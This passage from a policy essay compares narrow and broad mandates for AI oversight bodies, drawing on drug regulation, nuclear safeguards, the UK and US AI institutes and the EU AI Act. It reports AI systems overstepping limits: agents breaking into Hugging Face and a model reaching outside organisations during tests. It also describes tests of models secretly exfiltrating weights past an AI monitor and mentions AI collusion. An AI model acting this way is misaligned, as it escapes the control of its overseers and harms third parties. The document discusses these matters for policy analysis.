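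Lock-in can stop a narrow body from growing at all. An office that has spent five years hiring biologists and building tests for bioweapons has staff, suppliers and routines suited to that job, and the companies it oversees have organised their safety teams to match. Growth can also stop because people feel the problem has been solved. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem tends to surge and then fade as people realise what a solution would cost. A law against AI-made bioweapons might satisfy enough voters that Congress feels no pressure to pass a second one.

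Rival agencies also resist giving up work. If an AI office starts with weapons, the Federal Trade Commission will go on handling AI fraud and build up its own specialists. By the time the office wants to take on fraud, the commission will want to keep it. And a body may not want to grow, just as the Atomic Energy Commission did not want responsibility for the warm water that nuclear plants discharged.

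### What waiting costs

Whether to accept a narrow body depends on how much protection it gives in the meantime, and on how much it reduces the chance of a broad one. As an invented example, suppose advocates care about the next ten years. If they hold out for a broad body, Congress has a 10 percent chance of creating it in each year. If they accept a narrow body, it starts work at once, with a 5 percent chance in each year that Congress widens it. When the yearly chance is h, the expected number of years with a broad body is

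B = Σ [1 − (1 − h)^t], summed over t = 1 to 10

where each term is the chance that Congress has acted by year t.

| Choice | Chance of breadth each year | Expected years broad | Expected years narrow | Expected years with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out | 10% | 4.1 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Start narrow | 5% | 2.4 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Start narrow, strong lock-in | 1% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

Starting narrow gives up 1.8 years of broad coverage for 7.6 years of narrow coverage, so it is the better choice if a narrow body provides at least 23 percent as much protection as a broad one. With strong lock-in, the threshold rises to 38 percent. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from bioweapons and hacking would start narrow in either case, but someone who thinks nearly all of it comes from misalignment would wait for a broad body unless the narrow one also covered loss of control.

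The example counts every year equally. If AI becomes much more dangerous towards the end of the decade, having a broad body by then matters most. The chance of that is 65 percent for those who hold out for a broad law and 40 percent for those who start narrow, or 10 percent if lock-in is strong. All these numbers are guesses, and the yearly chance of a broad law could easily be 2 percent instead of 10, which would make holding out look much worse.

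### American drug regulation

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines. It also required labels to disclose certain dangerous ingredients listed in the law, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine. A company could sell almost anything else without testing it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not about what it could cure. Congress amended the law the next year to cover false claims about cures. This layering was quick but added very little, because the government had to prove that the seller meant to defraud people.

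By 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a new law, and a senator introduced a bill that year. It went through several versions without passing. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the product for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

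The FDA had no power to seize a medicine for being poisonous. It could seize this one for being mislabelled, because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal basis for seizing it. In June 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, although an application took effect automatically if officials did not object in time.

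Congress adopted a general standard of safety and required companies to provide the evidence, rather than adding diethylene glycol to the list of dangerous ingredients. That choice mattered in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better data. She became concerned about nerve damage in adults, and then about possible effects in pregnancy, before anyone had shown that the drug caused severe birth defects, a danger that no list from 1938 would have included. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children around the world but only a small number in the United States, where doctors had been handing out trial samples.

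The scandal broke in the American press in July 1962, and Congress passed a stricter law that October. It required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. The law had little to do with why thalidomide was dangerous, because the safety rule of 1938 had already kept the drug off the market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and the crisis gave him the votes for a bill he had designed for other reasons.

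Expertise also played a part. Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), describes how FDA reviewers had begun to consider whether drugs were effective long before the law required it. They reasoned that a useless drug for a serious illness was not really safe. Officials had turned a safety standard into an effectiveness standard, and Congress then confirmed and strengthened the practice.

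But the FDA has also failed to expand its authority, and has sometimes lost some of it. In 1996 it claimed authority over cigarettes, on the theory that nicotine is a drug. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress did not give the FDA that authority until 2009. In 1994, after heavy lobbying by makers of vitamins and herbal products, Congress limited the agency's control over dietary supplements, which companies can still sell without first proving that they are effective.

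### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. From the early 1970s, countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons signed a standard agreement covering all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors mostly counted the material at sites each government had declared.

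Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha itself. The regular inspectors had correctly checked the material Iraq declared but had missed the secret programme.

The IAEA first made better use of the powers it had. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared places, a right already in the standard agreement. North Korea refused such a request the following year, so the right did not help much against a government determined to resist. In 1995 the board approved other measures that needed no new authority, such as taking environmental samples at sites inspectors could already enter. In May 1997 it adopted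 the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that accept it to give much more information about their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

| Change | Time under the old rules | Trigger | Time from trigger to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety, 1938 | 32 years | Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | About eight months |
| Drug effectiveness, 1962 | 24 years | Thalidomide in the news, July 1962 | About three months |
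| Additional Protocol, 1997 | About 25 years | Discoveries in Iraq, 1991 | About six years |

The two drug laws each passed quickly after a disaster because somebody had already written a bill. The IAEA had nothing similar ready, and it needed agreement from many governments. The protocol still binds only the countries that accept it. More than 140 have done so, but Iran, which had been applying it voluntarily, stopped in 2021.

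IAEA safeguards support the narrow-first strategy less than they may appear to. Between 1972 and 1997, inspectors gained the right to look in more places, but the hazard they looked for, the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, barely changed. For AI, broader access may be just as important as covering more hazards. An institute that tests only the models companies choose to submit is in much the same position as an inspector limited to declared sites, because it may never learn what a company is running internally.

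### Britain's institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. Its first remit was very broad. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as The Independent recalled when the government renamed the institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* dropped bias and free speech and announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Yet Peter Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and told UK Parliament that the new name reflected what the team's priorities had always been.

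Sunak's words contradict part of that, because bias had been in the original remit. But Kyle was mostly right about the research. His *Letter AI Security Institute*, sent ten days after the announcement, ended with a warning that future risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control.

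That May the AI Security Institute published a full research plan, *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six areas of risk: hacking, dangerous science, other crimes, autonomous systems, the effects of AI on society, and manipulation of people. Only the first three closely match the threats that the government had emphasised in February. The institute also reserved the right to change the list as new risks emerge.

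The work on autonomous systems is about loss of control. Staff use methods from nuclear and aviation safety to trace how a failure could happen, then break the dangerous ability into smaller skills that they can test. They built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one test, a model has to do an ordinary job while copying out a model's weights without another AI system noticing. techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, described this research as a way to detect such abilities early. The AI Security Institute has continued in this direction, and in May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

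This is evidence that an institute can study a wide range of dangers even when its name and a ministerial statement emphasise only some of them. It is not good evidence of growth, since the institute was already interested in autonomous AI before 2025. The government removed part of the stated remit, and the researchers continued to work on most of what remained.

The AI Security Institute's resources have grown. It lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, after that summer's testing incidents, the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, so the government was also creating a new facility for a single threat.

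The institute has gained more money but not more power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot make companies share their models and that changing this would take legislation. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. More freedom to choose its research topics could not have helped the institute during that time.

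Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to help set standards for the private firms that test AI in Britain. They acknowledge that this would require a deliberate political decision to widen its mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. Their caution is sensible, because staff who are good at finding flaws in frontier models may be wasted on running a certification scheme, and a wider mandate could leave the institute with less time for the dangers it was founded to study.

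### The American centre

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute at the same time as Britain, to help develop standards for safety, security and testing. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a narrower focus on "demonstrable risks" such as weapons and hacking. It kept publishing for a while, and that September it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them less capable than American models, easier for attackers to hijack, and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives. The last finding had little to do with weapons or hacking, so the centre did not treat those examples as a limit.

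The centre's troubles in 2026 had more to do with leadership and money than with its list. ABC News reported that the government hired a new director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. In November it still had no permanent head, and its name had changed again.

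| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated remit in 2023 | All risks, from bias to the most extreme | Standards for safety, security and testing |
| Emphasis since 2025 | Security and crime, with a warning about risks from models themselves | "Demonstrable risks" such as hacking and chemical weapons |
| Yearly funding | £66 million, before the extra money promised in October 2026 | $10 million |
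| Published work in 2026 | Continuing, including on oversight of AI | Safety reports stopped by August |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

Congress considered making the centre permanent and larger. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Obernolte said that was too little for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

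At about the same time, Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a draft of their much larger AI bill, which would have made the centre a regulator of sorts. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the centre would have licensed the outside organisations that audit large developers, received reports of serious incidents and paid experts more than the normal federal scale. The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years. This was close to the outcome expected under the narrow-first strategy, because the bill would have added regulatory duties to a small testing body's existing work.

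The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, does not mention the centre. It gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but authorises no money for the office and no special powers to hire experts. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. The centre's staff could still help, since the centre and the new office would both be in the Department of Commerce. Obernolte may also have left the centre out because his other bill already covered it. But the sponsors were evidently willing to start a new office instead of building on the existing one.

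The narrow-first strategy assumes that legislators will give new duties to the body that already has the experts. They may do so if the body is respected, but if it has lost its director and stopped publishing, they may prefer a fresh start, and the years spent building it up would then count for much less. A narrow body that performs badly could therefore make a broad one less likely, even if it performs badly because of a shortage of money rather than its mandate.

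### The bodies that never grew

Famous cases make growth look more common than it is, because historians have more reason to write about a regulator that became powerful than about one that stayed small. Suppose a country founded 100 narrow bodies and 20 of them later became broad. Historians study 15 of those 20, but only 5 of the other 80. Growth would then appear in 75 percent of the bodies they studied, compared with 20 percent of all the bodies founded.

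Drug regulation and nuclear safeguards are well-studied cases that show how a narrow body can grow, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Other bodies have not grown in this way. The NTSB, founded in 1967, still cannot write safety rules, though Congress intended this limit. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972, never became a regulator, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

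A fairer test would follow a whole group of bodies from their founding, before anyone knew which would succeed. The AI institutes could be such a group. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like Britain's, and most are too new and too little known to have been chosen because they grew.

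## Can a law list dangers and still reach unlisted ones?

Legislators can write a narrow law so that it provides for unlisted dangers, rather than relying on a later law to widen it. They can end the list with a general phrase, let the agency add to it, require regular reports or reviews, or let the agency investigate more dangers than it can act on. These methods differ mainly in who decides about a new danger. That may be a judge, an official, the company itself or a future legislature. US drug law is a hard test of several of these methods because chemists have deliberately invented drugs that were not on the list.

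### Residual clauses

A residual clause applies to a new danger as soon as it appears. The agency decides that the danger falls under the clause, and a court decides whether the agency was right. No court interpreted the clause in SB 1047 because Newsom vetoed the bill, but judges have read older residual clauses narrowly.

A 1919 law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Prosecutors used it against William McBoyle over a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out his conviction, reading the final phrase as limited to vehicles that travel on land because it followed a list of road vehicles. Congress added aircraft in 1945. Similarly, if an AI oversight body's mandate listed weapons and then added "any other harm of similar severity",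 a judge might read that phrase as covering only harms that resemble weapons attacks. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating that the clause covers harms of any kind if they are severe enough.

Courts can also strike down a residual clause for being too vague. One federal sentencing law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes with explosives, then added a residual clause covering any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court struck down that clause in 2015, after four earlier cases had failed to settle what it covered. Judges tolerate more vagueness in ordinary regulation than in a law like this one, which added years to prison sentences. An AI law could therefore reserve criminal penalties for the listed dangers and use its residual clause only for tests and safety orders.

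### Letting the agency add to the list

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists drugs in five schedules, with the strictest controls on Schedule I. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a drug without asking Congress, but the ordinary procedure requires a scientific evaluation by the health department and a public rulemaking. In late 1979, an altered version of the medical opioid fentanyl began killing people in California. The government did not list it until September 1981, and chemists moved on to other versions.

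Congress responded in 1984 by letting the government list a drug temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Officials had to give 30 days' notice and consider three factors instead of the usual eight. A temporary listing lasted a year, with a possible six-month extension. In 2012 Congress lengthened this to two years, with a possible one-year extension. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the temporary listing power in 1991, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to give an AI office a similar power.

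In 1986 Congress also passed an analogue law. It treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if people are meant to consume it, its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the top two schedules, and it has a similar effect or the seller claims it does. The law covers a new drug immediately, but only a trial settles whether it applies, often after chemists testify for both sides. Some sellers labelled their products "not for human consumption" to try to avoid the law. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one drug, although other courts have generally upheld it.

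| Drug | First US reports | Schedule I listing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-methylfentanyl | Late 1979 | September 1981 | Nearly two years |
| Acetyl fentanyl | Deaths from March 2013 | July 2015, temporary | 28 months |
| Isotonitazene, a different type of opioid | 2019 | August 2020, temporary | About a year |

The emergency procedure itself was fast. The DEA listed acetyl fentanyl about eight weeks after giving notice. Noticing the problem, gathering evidence and deciding to act took the other two years, so a quicker procedure would have saved little time.

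In February 2018 the DEA stopped adding fentanyl variants one by one and temporarily listed the whole class, which it defined by five ways of altering the fentanyl molecule. Congress extended the order repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police encounters with these variants had fallen by about 90 percent, although China, a major source, had adopted a similar rule in 2019. Researchers complained that the class included chemicals that might be harmless or medically useful.

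Even so, closing the gaps in a list does little good if officials cannot control what is already on it. Yearly American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022. Most of these deaths involved ordinary illicit fentanyl, which had been a controlled drug since 1970.

An AI office would have one advantage over the DEA, because AI failures, unlike some new drugs, are not usually designed to stay off a legal list. But chemists can define a class of drugs by its chemical structure, and nobody can yet define a class of AI failures that precisely. So an AI office would probably have to add dangers one at a time or use categories as loose as "loss of control".

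### The EU's general definition and four named risks

The EU's AI Act sets a general standard and uses a list only as a minimum. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

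The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, had argued a month earlier that the set of possible harms from advanced AI "remains open", so companies must look for new risks while managing known ones. The code tries to make them do both. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a procedure for a developer to complete before it puts a model on the market:

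1. List possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer has to consider past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk, and keep those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.
3. Add the code's four named risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and manipulation), whatever the analysis found.
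4. Write scenarios for every risk on the resulting list, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the process.

The tests in step 4 must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. The developer must define measurable levels of danger for the four named risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if such levels are unsuitable.

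This procedure covers much more than the American lists do. The code gives "public mental health" as an example of what to consider in step 1, so a developer should at least think about chatbots that encourage delusions. It also names "colluding" with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, which is a reason to test agents in groups, as Vaid did. But if older, weaker models also drew users into delusions, a developer could exclude that risk in step 2 by arguing that it is not specific to the most advanced models. The risk might not count as harmful manipulation either, because the code describes manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs, and a chatbot that merely flatters its users may have no strategy.

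The main weakness is that the developer decides which additional risks count, and each one it finds means more work and perhaps a delayed release. The AI Office can disagree, but it needs enough staff to notice what a developer has left out. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had asked for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. They also warned that following the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" there.

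### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents. Under *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, it can also evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. This power covers any systemic risk, whether or not the code names it.

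The power to demand changes has more conditions. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", or make a developer's own promises binding. The Act thus covers a wide range of hazards and grants strong powers, a combination that the American bills of 2024 to 2026 mostly avoided.

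The first serious test came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing and an Anthropic model, also being tested, gained access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

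The AI Office sent AI developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned the power to recall them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (October 2026).

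Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. On 6 December, more than four months after its powers began, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The biggest legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. The code's four named risks include hacking and loss of control, but both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told reporters that this may put them outside the Act. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the EU's mandate covers almost any danger from a model on the market but misses some of the same dangers in the laboratory. Developers that signed the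 code also agreed to assess risks during development, so they may have promised more than the EU can enforce under the Act.

### Reports and review dates

A duty to report new dangers leaves the legislature to decide whether the law should cover them. The Romney bill relied on such a duty. California's SB 53 includes a version of it, requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update some of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider scientific developments, other governments' thresholds, and whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply.

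These reviews are of limited use for new dangers because they cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which concern technology scope. The law does not require a yearly review of its list of catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's emergency office must also publish a yearly summary of safety incidents, which might reveal a gap in the list, but only legislators could close it.

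A yearly report adds less delay than an unwilling legislature. Suppose a new danger can appear at any time of year, and legislators have a one-in-four chance of acting on each report. On average, six months pass before the first report and another three years before legislators act, so publishing the report more quickly would hardly shorten the total delay.

Fixed review dates work better if legislators' inaction has a consequence. The fentanyl order had an expiry date, so Congress had to keep voting to extend it. However, an expiry date is risky if legislators are deadlocked, because the protection could lapse while the danger remains.

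A law can also let additions to its list take effect automatically. Under a 1990 law on closing military bases, an independent commission's list of closures took effect after the president approved it unless Congress voted to reject the whole list, which it never did in four rounds. An AI law could let an office's proposed additions take effect after 60 days unless Congress objected. This would be much faster than waiting for a new law, but the president could veto Congress's attempt to block an addition.

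### Investigating widely, compelling narrowly

Legislators can also let an agency investigate any serious danger but stop products only for dangers listed in the law. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an extreme case because it can only recommend changes. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count the recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it.

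That is an impressive rate for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but the rate gives a small change to a training manual the same weight as a new safety system for every railway. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended automatic controls that could stop a train if its crew made a mistake. Congress did not require them until 2008, a month after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in December 2020. By the NTSB's count, more than 300 people had died since 1969 in accidents that the system could have prevented.

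The NTSB also depends on other agencies with broad powers. When it finds an unexpected fault in an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration can order airlines to fix it. If an AI body recommended action on a danger outside every regulator's mandate, no agency could require companies to follow the recommendation. Separating investigation from enforcement therefore does not fully replace a broad mandate.

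A law that lets an AI office investigate unlisted dangers, but not halt models over them, could still help with some of those dangers. Suppose the office can obtain data on any serious harm but can halt a model only for four listed threats. If it found that a chatbot was making users delusional, it could publish the evidence, and state attorneys general could use it in consumer protection suits. This would help much less if the office found an unlisted danger that could kill thousands of people within days.

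*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register of frontier models as a foundation for later regulation. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested their models and what risks they knew about, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration.

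The disclosure duty suits unforeseen dangers well, because officials don't need to know in advance what to look for. But a power to suspend any model that seems risky enough is as broad as a licence, and raises the same questions about accountability. Legislators who wanted the register without a broad regulator could limit suspension to listed dangers, or make suspensions for anything else expire after a few weeks.

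### How the devices compare

The ratings below are judgements based on these cases. Accountability means how easily legislators and the public can see who decided that a danger counts and reverse that decision. The last column refers to US courts, except in the entry for the EU's design.

| Device | Speed against a new danger | Accountability | Exposure to challenge in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual clause | Immediate, if the agency is willing to use it | Low: the limits emerge case by case | High, especially with criminal penalties |
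| Agency adds items | Weeks once it has evidence | Fairly high if additions are public and temporary | Low to moderate: the Supreme Court upheld temporary drug listing |
| General definition with compulsory items, as in the EU | Potentially fast, but the developer looks first | Moderate: high for the named risks, low for the rest | Untested, with a dispute over research likely |
| Report to the legislature | Slow, often years | High: legislators decide | Very low |
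| Fixed review dates | Slow, unless inaction has a consequence | High | Very low |
| Wide investigation, listed powers to compel | Fast to investigate, slow to stop an unlisted danger | High: findings are public and the powers are clear | Low |
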